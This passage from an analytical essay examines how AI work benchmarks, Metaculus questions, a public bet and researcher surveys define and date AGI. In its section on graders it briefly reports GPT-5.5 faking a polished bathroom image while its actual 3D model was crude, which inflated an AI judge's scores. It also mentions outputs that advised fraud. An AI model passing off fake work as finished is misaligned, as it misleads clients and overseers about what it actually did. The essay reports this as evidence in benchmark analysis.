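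AutomationBench fits "paid work" least well, because its workflow patterns come from a platform that companies use for automation. Many of these workflows already run without a person, though somebody had to set them up. Neither of these tests has a human score to compare with the AI's, so we can't tell from a pass rate of 43% or 41% whether an employee would do better.

### Workers as judges

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, covers far more kinds of work in much less depth. It used GPT-4 to select the O*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. About 63% qualified, and the results so far cover 6,648 of them. GPT-5 wrote short examples of each task that included all the necessary information. Then 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in at most 700 words.

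People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements and a manager could use it as it is. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across 60,845 ratings, 60.0% of answers got at least a 7.

That average covers all the models, including old and small ones. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models improved from about 60% in mid-2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

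No human wrote competing answers, so raters had to imagine the "average worker". Real workers' answers would presumably sometimes score below 7 too.

### Does task length explain the gap?

In 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the tests or from the software around the model.

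Freelance projects are about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, which could explain the difference in results. GDPval win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. The decline is much gentler in the MIT data, about 6.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length, so a fourfold increase would mean a drop of only about four points.

On METR's software tasks, success falls four times as steeply with task length. Even with that slope, making the tasks four times as long would reduce a 39% success rate only to about 25%, far above 1.7%. On the Remote Labor Index itself, success doesn't fall with length, according to the Center for AI Safety. Models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

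The MIT time estimates are somewhat suspect. Raters judged that a tenth of the tasks would take a worker 25 hours or more, yet an answer of 700 words can complete them. If the estimates are very noisy, the true slope is steeper than the measured one. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 for the true slope to match METR's, and they consider an error that large implausible.

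### How much the brief explains

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how GPT-5 performs with less detailed instructions by cutting GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the task and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. This is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on how fully a task is specified, but it had no comparison group of professionals working from the short prompts, so it can't show whether vagueness hurts GPT-5 more than it hurts people.

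A third test in Brand and Burnham's review, APEX-Agents, fits the same pattern. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and the relevant files are hidden among duplicates and unrelated projects. The tasks take experts only about two hours, but the top score in February 2026 was 30%, against 74% on GDPval. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because the people who built APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for AI.

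The brief can't explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, since both give the AI everything it needs.

### Which jobs get in

The best remaining explanation for that gap is that the two tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the usual output is an office document. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in 3D modeling, architecture, animation and audio. Evaluators rated 46% of the early AI deliverables on the index as poor quality and 36% as incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data collection.

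Practical decisions about grading produced much of this difference. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, which builds the parts of a website that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a browser. Models are good at programming, so leaving it out probably lowers their scores. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or communication between people, which probably raises models' scores. Neither group appears to have intended to make AI look better or worse, but someone could easily do so by choosing which test to cite.

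All these samples are also sparse. The published GDPval results cover 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks in its occupations, or 14%. Under Sun and colleagues' classification, GDPval covers 16 of 55 subfields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 because Sun and colleagues designed it around them, but its current public version has 19 tasks in business and finance and two in law.

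### Acceptable, equal or preferred

The cleanest evidence concerns the pass mark. Mertens and colleagues report results for three pass marks, using the same answers and the same ratings:

| Pass mark | Share of AI answers that pass |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: meets the minimum without edits | 60.0% |
| Equal: at least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| Preferred: better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

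AI does most of the tasks, almost exactly half of them, or about a quarter, depending only on the minimum rating that counts as success.

GDPval allows a similar calculation. Patwardhan and colleagues took deliverables by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's and asked other professionals how bad they were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", about 48% were acceptable but not as good as the human's, and 23% were better than the human's, contrary to the original verdict. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unusable, that is about 18% of all its deliverables. Lowering the pass mark from "equal" to "acceptable" would therefore roughly double GPT-5's result, from 39% to about 82%.

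This also explains much of the apparent gap between GDPval and the MIT study. GDPval results are usually reported on the harder standard, and the MIT study's on the easier "acceptable" standard. On the "acceptable" standard, GPT-5 gets about 82% on GDPval, and the best models of the time got more than 70% in the MIT study.

The pass mark explains less of the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, which counts ties as passes, as GDPval does. A deliverable fails if a client would reject it and passes if it is as good as the freelancer's, so the rating scale has no obvious place for work that is slightly worse but acceptable. In GDPval, evaluators gave that verdict more often than any other when GPT-5 lost. The automation rate may therefore understate how often a client would pay, though probably not by enough to explain the low scores. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's deliverables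 and says that none would be acceptable as finished work.

Scores also depend on the grader. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human evaluators on earlier models. On newer models, its scores were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9% where humans gave 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% where humans gave 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. Catching this requires opening the 3D file in software that the judge can't reliably operate. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress, but its scores are far too inflated to determine whether AI has crossed a fixed threshold.

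### Do the scores track economic value?

Scale AI, which helped to build the Remote Labor Index, argues that freelance projects give the clearest view of what AI agents can do on their own, because each has a brief, a price and a deliverable. Such projects have an advantage over exam questions because someone paid for the work, which shows that it had value.

GDPval's results can also be turned into time saved. Suppose an expert needs H minutes to do a task, the AI needs M minutes, and checking the AI's work takes R minutes. The expert uses the AI's version with probability w and otherwise does the task from scratch. The expected time is

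M + R + (1 − w) × H.

Trying the AI first therefore saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H. Patwardhan and colleagues found that H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took less than five minutes, so the break-even win rate is about 28%. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. That saving is useful, but far smaller than the raw difference in speed, since GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the expert. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have made the expert slower.

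The pass mark also affects this calculation, and a company with lower standards saves much more time with the same model. If the expert were willing to use anything acceptable, w would be about 82%, and the expected time would fall to about 186 minutes, less than half the time the expert needs alone.

The formula omits the harm done by catastrophic errors. About 3% of GPT-5's losses, or nearly 2% of all its deliverables, involved such errors, including wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. A professional who made one on every 55 tasks would soon lose their job and might face legal action. Clients also pay for a person who is accountable for mistakes, which none of these tests measure because they end when the AI hands over the file.

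These tests also leave out interaction. In real projects, clients change their minds, and workers ask questions and sometimes find out halfway through that the request made no sense. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the AI one prompt and grade one result. The Remote Labor Index also excludes tutoring and project management, which are mostly interaction. Brand and Burnham expect AI that does better on such tests to be more useful in practice, but mainly as an assistant on separate tasks. They think that even if AI scored very high, people would keep these jobs but do more delegating and checking. This seems right for the tests as they stand, although an agent that could do all 240 freelance projects could presumably also handle some questions from a client.

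Mazeika and colleagues go further, arguing that an AI able to automate all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly for it, would probably have many general human mental skills and so could learn new jobs as they appeared. If so, a very high score would be evidence of generality as well as economic value. However, the condition about narrow training is hard to check, and companies have a strong incentive to train on freelance design work once it becomes a well-known benchmark.

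None of the five tests includes physical work, which can make their results misleading. In the MIT study, AI did best in installation, maintenance and repair, where 69% of its answers were acceptable, and worst in law, with 50%. This doesn't show that AI is a better mechanic than lawyer, because the study covers only the written parts of a mechanic's job, such as explaining a fault to a customer, and not the repairs.

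## Forecasting questions and the dates they produce

A forecasting question about the date of AGI needs written conditions that other people can use to settle it years later. These *resolution criteria* name the tests, the scores and usually the people who rule on doubtful cases. Forecasters estimate the date when a system will meet the criteria, but people often cite that date without mentioning the criteria.

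Some forecasts set no conditions for judging whether they came true. The investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report 2026* in October with nine predictions, the last of which was "AGI 2027". In his Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), Jason Lee asks how anyone will grade it, since the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich marked his ten previous predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong. He says that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to meet.

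### Two lists on Metaculus

On the website Metaculus, anyone can submit a forecast, and the site combines the forecasts into a community prediction. Two of its questions about AGI have each attracted about 1,800 forecasters or more. The older one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
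- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can pin down ("The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big")
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

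The question describes these tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, but three-quarters of the students who take the SAT score below the 75th percentile by definition.

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the original text of the Metaculus question, which also required the system's training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus has since dropped that limit, which would probably have disqualified most large language models because developers train them on much of the web. Forecasts made before and after the change therefore concern different thresholds, even though the question's title is the same.

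The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has a harder list:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, once it has suitable robot hardware
- score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and 90% on average
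- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only its first answer to each

The human baseline is also different, because these tasks only have to be possible for "at least some humans", and nothing requires the same human to do all four. Probably nobody could get 90% on MMLU unaided, since even the composite expert baseline is slightly lower than that.

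Metaculus' median forecasts have moved about a good deal:

| Time of forecast | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In early December 2026, the median for general AI was 15 April 2030, almost the same date Metaculus had given 22 months earlier. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* records an older median for weakly general AI of 18 October 2025, which has already passed.

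People use both lists as forecasts of AGI, but in October 2026 the first list's date was more than three years earlier than the second's. Someone can therefore support a nearer or later date by choosing which list to cite.

In October, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the date for weakly general AI would be 23 September 2026 or earlier, which had already passed. Some of them may not have updated their forecasts. But the answer can also be a past date, because the question resolves to the day the successful system was first publicly described, even if the judges accept it much later.

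The date a forecast gives can also depend on whether the site reports a mean or a median. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money prediction market that copies Metaculus's criteria for general AI, has shown an expected date in 2036. That date is a mean, while Metaculus reports a median. If 2028, 2029, 2030, 2036 and 2060 are equally likely, the median is 2030 and the mean is 2036.6, so two sites with the same forecast could publish dates six years apart.

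### What is holding up each question

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four criteria for weakly general AI as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game.

His count is a little generous. The SAT result is solid, since GPT-4 scored about 700 on the mathematics section and the pass mark in 2016 was 600. But on Winogrande, the question's example of a robust test, GPT-3 got only about 78% and GPT-4 got 87.5%. Today's much stronger models would very probably pass.

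The Turing test is more doubtful. GPT-4.5's best-known result comes from five-minute conversations judged by students and online participants. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, written in 2023, describes a tougher test. In the finals, each of four judges questioned one bot and one person for 25 minutes, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The essay predicted that this would be the hardest of the four items because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weakness can spend the rest of the session on it. The bot also has to hide its strengths, because giving the exact population of Norway from memory would make it seem less human.

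Even a flawless imitator would often fail, because judges who could only guess would each be wrong half the time. The chance of fooling at least two out of four would be 11/16, or 69%. The essay mentions this problem but gives no figure. "Reliably" passing such a test must therefore mean something less strict than passing every time, but the question doesn't define the term.

Nobody can now settle the matter by entering the Loebner Prize, because the organisers discontinued it after the 2019 contest, which had no judges. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025.

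Montezuma's Revenge is famous among AI researchers because the player has to do a lot of things correctly before earning any points. In 2018, an OpenAI program sometimes found all 24 rooms, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and could do nothing else. The item is hard because it has to be done with limited play and by the same system that does the other three. When GPT-4 was new, the software designer Andy Matuschak thought a specially trained version could manage those three but would be too slow to play in real time. Speed may not matter, though, because the criterion limits how much play the system learns from and doesn't clearly forbid pausing the game while the system chooses a move.

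Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, makes it hard to believe that an Atari game from 1984 is beyond the best current systems. But for the question to resolve, somebody has to demonstrate that a system can play the game, or a developer has to state credibly that its system can, and AI companies have little commercial reason to do either. The September 2027 date is therefore partly a forecast of when someone will provide that demonstration or statement.

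For the general AI list, the average score on MMLU is no longer an obstacle, but the minimum of 75% in every subject could be. Gema and colleagues checked the exam for mistakes and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. A system that knew virology perfectly might score below 75% because it disagreed with the answer key. If so, errors in one of the exam's 57 subjects would keep it from qualifying as AGI, which nobody could have intended. The APPS item has a milder problem, because companies have largely moved on to harder programming tests and a model could be good enough without anyone publishing its score.

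That leaves the long Turing test and the car as the items that might come last. In October 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) was May 2029, four years before the June 2033 that forecasters then gave for the complete list. The two groups of forecasters weren't the same, and only 175 people had answered the Turing test question. Still, the gap suggests that forecasters expected something other than the Turing test to come last, probably the car.

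Robots have improved quickly since then. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes tests in which Anthropic's models tried to make a four-legged robot carry out a series of tasks. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of them alone. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one in under ten minutes. People helped by the earlier model had needed 181 minutes for the whole set. But directing a walking robot is very different from fitting small parts together.

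### Does the list add up to generality?

Critics of both lists say the items are narrow. A company could train a language model specifically on Winograd schemas, SAT questions and Montezuma's Revenge, and the model might pass without getting any better at other tasks, such as planning a holiday.

Defenders reply that one unified system has to do all the tasks. For example, it must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question and describe its progress while it plays a game or builds something. The question's author added this rule to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. Defenders argue that a system that can do such different things without separate parts for each can presumably do much more.

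The critics reasonably answer that the rule restricts how the system is put together, not how its developers trained it. A single neural network with extra training on four tasks is still unified, and it can talk about what it is doing. A pass would therefore be decent evidence of generality if an ordinary chatbot met the criteria as a by-product of getting better at everything, but hardly any evidence if a company had trained a model specifically to meet them.

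People disagree widely about how demanding the harder list is. Bettors in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, gave a 76% chance that the system that satisfies the list will not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Matuschak thought the list described something closer to a weak superintelligence than to AGI. By his own standard, GPT-4 was already an AGI, though a "weak, slow, amnesiac" one.

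Metaculus also allows a developer's "confident credible statement" to settle either question. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced the AGI era at the launch of Astra, but his remarks didn't settle either question because he talked about AGI in general and not about model cars or virology. So three months later, forecasters were still predicting the date of the first general AI system.

### Waiting for the last item

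A list that requires every item is met only when its last item is met. By Mollick's count, a rule requiring three of the four items would have dated weakly general AI to 2025, when GPT-4.5 passed its Turing test. The actual rule requires all four, and the Atari game item has not yet been met. Requiring every item applies the minimum rule to dates instead of scores, and it becomes stricter as the list gets longer.

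If a list has ten independent items, each with an 80% chance of being done by a given year, the chance that all ten are done is 0.8^10, or 11%. The chance that at least eight are done is much higher:

45 × 0.8^8 × 0.2^2 + 10 × 0.8^9 × 0.2 + 0.8^10 = 30% + 27% + 11% = 68%.

The three terms are the chances of exactly eight, exactly nine and all ten. The 45 is the number of ways to pick the two items that fail.

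Suppose each unachieved item has a 20% chance of being achieved in any given year. The median wait is then about three years for a single item, six for eight out of ten, and 12 for all ten. Starting from the end of 2026, three forecasters who agree on every item's chances could still give dates of 2030, 2033 and 2039, because one is thinking of a typical item and the others are applying different pass rules.

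Real items aren't independent, since faster progress in AI would help with most of them. One way to allow for this is to assume that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each item has a 95% chance in the fast case and a 65% chance in the slow one. Each item's average chance is still 80%, but the chance of all ten rises from 11% to 31%, while the chance of at least eight falls from 68% to 63%. Correlation therefore matters much more under a rule that requires all ten items than under one that allows two failures.

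### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose the forgiving kind of rule for the ten tasks they drew up in December 2024. The tasks are the subject of a bet, which Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, set out in detail. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. They sorted the tasks by the kind of person who could do them:

| Human baseline | Tasks |
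|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, plot twists and jokes included; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; master the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

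They agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in hardware. An AI therefore doesn't need a body to pass this list, whereas the Metaculus question has four compulsory items, including the model car.

The bet is also less strict about requiring a single system. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost, for which Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Nobody needs to have done a task publicly, because an agreed panel of judges will decide what was feasible. This avoids the problem with Montezuma's Revenge, where a capable system might never be tested on the game, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the judges.

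Because the rule is eight out of ten, an AI can fail two tasks from the hardest group and still pass. Suppose it is certain to complete the six tasks in the first two groups and has a 50% chance of completing each of the other four. The average chance per task is again 80%. The probability of completing at least eight tasks is 69%, nearly the same as before, but the probability of completing all ten is only 6%.

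Under a clarification to the bet, an AI succeeds at converting proofs only if it manages all 20 papers out of 20. An AI with a 95% success rate per paper would have a 36% chance of doing this, and it would need a rate of nearly 97% per paper for an even chance.

Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he would need to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be fair. (Both will donate their stakes to charity whoever wins.) In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The bet's pass rule magnifies the disagreement. If the ten tasks are independent and equally hard, 17% corresponds to a 60% chance of success on each task, and 91% corresponds to an 89% chance.

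The forecasters might well answer differently now that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether such a result is a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery and how much humans were involved. They could also need months just to assess the screenplays.

### Every task and every occupation

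Before there were many prediction sites, most dates for human-level AI came from surveys of researchers. In a survey, the questionnaire's definition sets the threshold for human-level AI, and nobody judges afterwards whether it has been met. The dates below are now of historical interest, but they show how much a question's wording can affect the answers.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by companies. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation.

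Forecasting a later date for automating every occupation than for automating every task is almost backwards. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or come very close. The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), found the same pattern, with a 50% chance of automating every occupation only after 122 years.

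Two other surveys asked about most tasks instead of all of them. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks humans are paid to do. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them.

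| Year of survey | Threshold | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Every task | 2061 |
| 2016 | Every occupation | About 2138 |
| 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | About 2043 |
| 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | About 2068 |
| 2019 | More than 90% of tasks, against the median paid human | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every occupation | 2164 |
| 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

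Grace and colleagues don't know why people answered their two questions so differently, but they offer several possibilities. The question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the one about occupations didn't. Some people may have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Others may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

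The physical explanation looks weak. The survey also asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Respondents who saw robotics as the main obstacle would probably have named manual occupations instead.

The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before people estimated when all occupations would be automated, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, then had to name one of the last jobs to be automated. That directs attention to the last job, which determines the date when a threshold requires everything. The phrase "every task" doesn't suggest any particular task, so people may have imagined a fairly typical one and underestimated how long the last would take. If so, 2116 fits the definition better than 2047 does, but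 that doesn't make it a better forecast.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do different shares of paid tasks. Their respondents thought machines could already do 21.5% in 2018 and would be able to do 60% in 10 years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. On these estimates, going from 90% to 99% takes as long as going from 21.5% to 90%, so the date for a definition that says "nearly all" tasks can vary by 25 years depending on which share it means.

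The results make less sense when compared across surveys. Zhang and colleagues set an easier threshold than "every task", since machines could fail at almost a tenth of the tasks and only had to beat the median worker. Their respondents still said 2060, one year from the date that similar researchers surveyed in 2016 had given for every task. Many respondents probably have a rough idea of when "human-level AI" will arrive and give that date regardless of the exact definition. If so, a change of wording matters when it makes people picture something different, as the list of occupations did, but may have no effect when it only makes the definition stricter or looser.

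Other choices by the people running the surveys also have large effects. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half years and asked for probabilities. The 50% point for machines doing every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. The date of 2047 comes from weighting the two formats equally and averaging people's probability curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* finds that taking the median instead of the average changes the result a lot, with very little reason to think it an improvement.

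### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defines AGI much more exactly. The system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much as human labour. The professional's performance is fixed at its 2025 level, so the baseline does not rise as workers start to use AI.

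The median expert said 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, was 2047. These dates are about 17 to 20 years later than Metaculus' median for general AI. Unlike Metaculus' definition, the one used here doesn't require a robot, but it does require excellence in every desk job, which is far more than Metaculus' exam questions and programming exercises.

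The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional. The institute first asked for the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked for the date, assuming that happened. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The experts' 75% point was 2065, which gives an unconditional chance of 60% by that year, so the unconditional chance would reach 50% around 2057. Lee gives the panel's median as 2050 without mentioning the condition.

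The panel has also been too cautious in the short term. Its experts expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that most forecasts of the past 18 months were also too cautious, with superforecasters among the furthest behind. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium problems was about 2054, about 28 years after AI actually did so.

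Epoch AI reviewed forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, who answered a question using the same "every task" definition as Grace and colleagues. Half of them expected machines to meet it by 2030. Published researchers given the same wording in 2023 had arrived at 2047, so changing who was asked moved the date by 17 years. The 421 forecasters' predictions for 2025 were good on the whole. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

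But within that group, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no better at predicting benchmark scores than people who expected them later. Some people who expect them later also expect rapid progress on benchmarks, but think high scores are weak evidence that a machine can do every task. We can't determine whether they are right from a year of accurate score predictions.

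## Whether any list or baseline can be justified

Forecasters who agree about test scores but disagree about AGI would have less to argue about if someone could show that one standard was correct. In the best-known recent attempt, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current AI already has general intelligence.

### No individual can do everything

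Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted in a discussion on a philosophy blog, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the rest of their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No individual masters every domain or avoids mistakes, so general intelligence can't require either.
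3. It requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in them.
4. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and should judge machines in the same way.
5. Current language models show at least as much breadth and depth as we expect of a person.
6. So current language models have general intelligence.

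To support the fifth premise, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest requires ordinary conversation, and they cite a 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual human. The next requires expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads. They think models have reached both, and that the top tier, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, is more than we ask of people.

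The second premise is right, and it is a strong argument against rules that require a pass in every domain. Perhaps 4% to 15% of people would reach the median in all of ten broad abilities. But an intelligence might still need the abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, even if it needn't be good at everything.

Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require a working body, since Stephen Hawking could hardly move. They argue that it doesn't require independent goals either, since the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers, spoke only when asked. They also argue that it doesn't require fast learning, since a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, makes a similar point about people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory problems but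 may still be generally intelligent.

Each example is fairly convincing alone, but they don't show that a system could lack all of these abilities at once. Hawking, for example, had goals of his own and remembered his conversations. Daniel Story, another commenter, noted that if the definition covers almost all human cognitive tasks, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues can't dismiss those tasks as human-centred without changing the domain list. They could reply that "almost all" allows exceptions, but then they need to say how many.

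Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object to the third and fifth premises. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on tests that companies can train for. Their best evidence is a comparison of people and models judging the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lose confidence or decline to judge, while models gave confident answers. The ratings alone don't show this difference, which matters a great deal in practice.

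Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings to show that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of work tasks, but those ratings are opinions about which tasks AI could speed up. They also play down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques, sometimes applied to obscure problems. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that an internal model had solved ten open problems, one dating from 1999, and published computer-checkable proofs. Those proofs may recombine known techniques, but so do many proofs written by people.

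In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat Legg and Hutter's definition as what AGI originally meant, yet they complain that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence without knowledge of the process behind it. These positions are in tension because Legg and Hutter's definition is purely behavioural, with a formula that counts only the rewards an agent earns. The reply would be stronger if it dropped the complaint about process and kept the one about breadth.

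In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) bases his objection entirely on process. He rejects the fourth premise because people built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. He would accept a claim of AGI only if the known mechanism couldn't fully account for what a system does. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this condition, however capable, and people would also fail it if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

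The philosopher Tim Maudlin points out on Daily Nous that an enormous table of stored replies could hold any typed conversation without being intelligent, so intelligence can't be defined by behaviour alone. He treats behaviour as evidence that people should weigh with everything else they know. For example, a quick look is enough to identify fruit in a shop, unless convincing fakes are common. The general principle is right, but it doesn't settle which explanation best fits current models. Stored replies are a poor explanation for Astra's near-perfect score on games it had never seen.

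Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. This works well for a system that closely resembles one or the other, but one with a jagged profile resembles both. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that strange errors don't prove that an AI lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excellent results on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, don't show broad ability. If so, neither olympiad medals nor Toby Walsh's search for things that an eight-year-old can do better than Astra can settle whether an AI has general intelligence.

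### Choosing a threshold for a purpose

*Turing cycles* (2026), another reply to Chen and colleagues, concludes that their question is a bigger problem than their answer. Questions about AGI are easier to answer once someone specifies what the answer will be used for.

The argument for this approach is short. People use thresholds to make decisions. Different decisions depend on different abilities, and mistakes have different costs. A list and baseline can therefore be right for one decision and wrong for another. Reasonable choices for three purposes might look like this:

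| Purpose | Domain list | Human baseline | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting job loss | Tasks in paid work, weighted by the time they take | The usual worker, with the usual tools | Decided job by job, with cost included |
| Judging danger | A few hazardous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks | People skilled enough to do serious harm | A pass in any one domain raises the alarm |
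| Comparing minds | Broad abilities, including those that every healthy person has | Ordinary adults | None; the result is a profile |

An AI can be dangerous because of its ability in one domain, even if it fails the every-domain rule for generality. For example, an AI that could break into power stations would be dangerous even if it couldn't read a map, so waiting for AGI before taking precautions would be a mistake.

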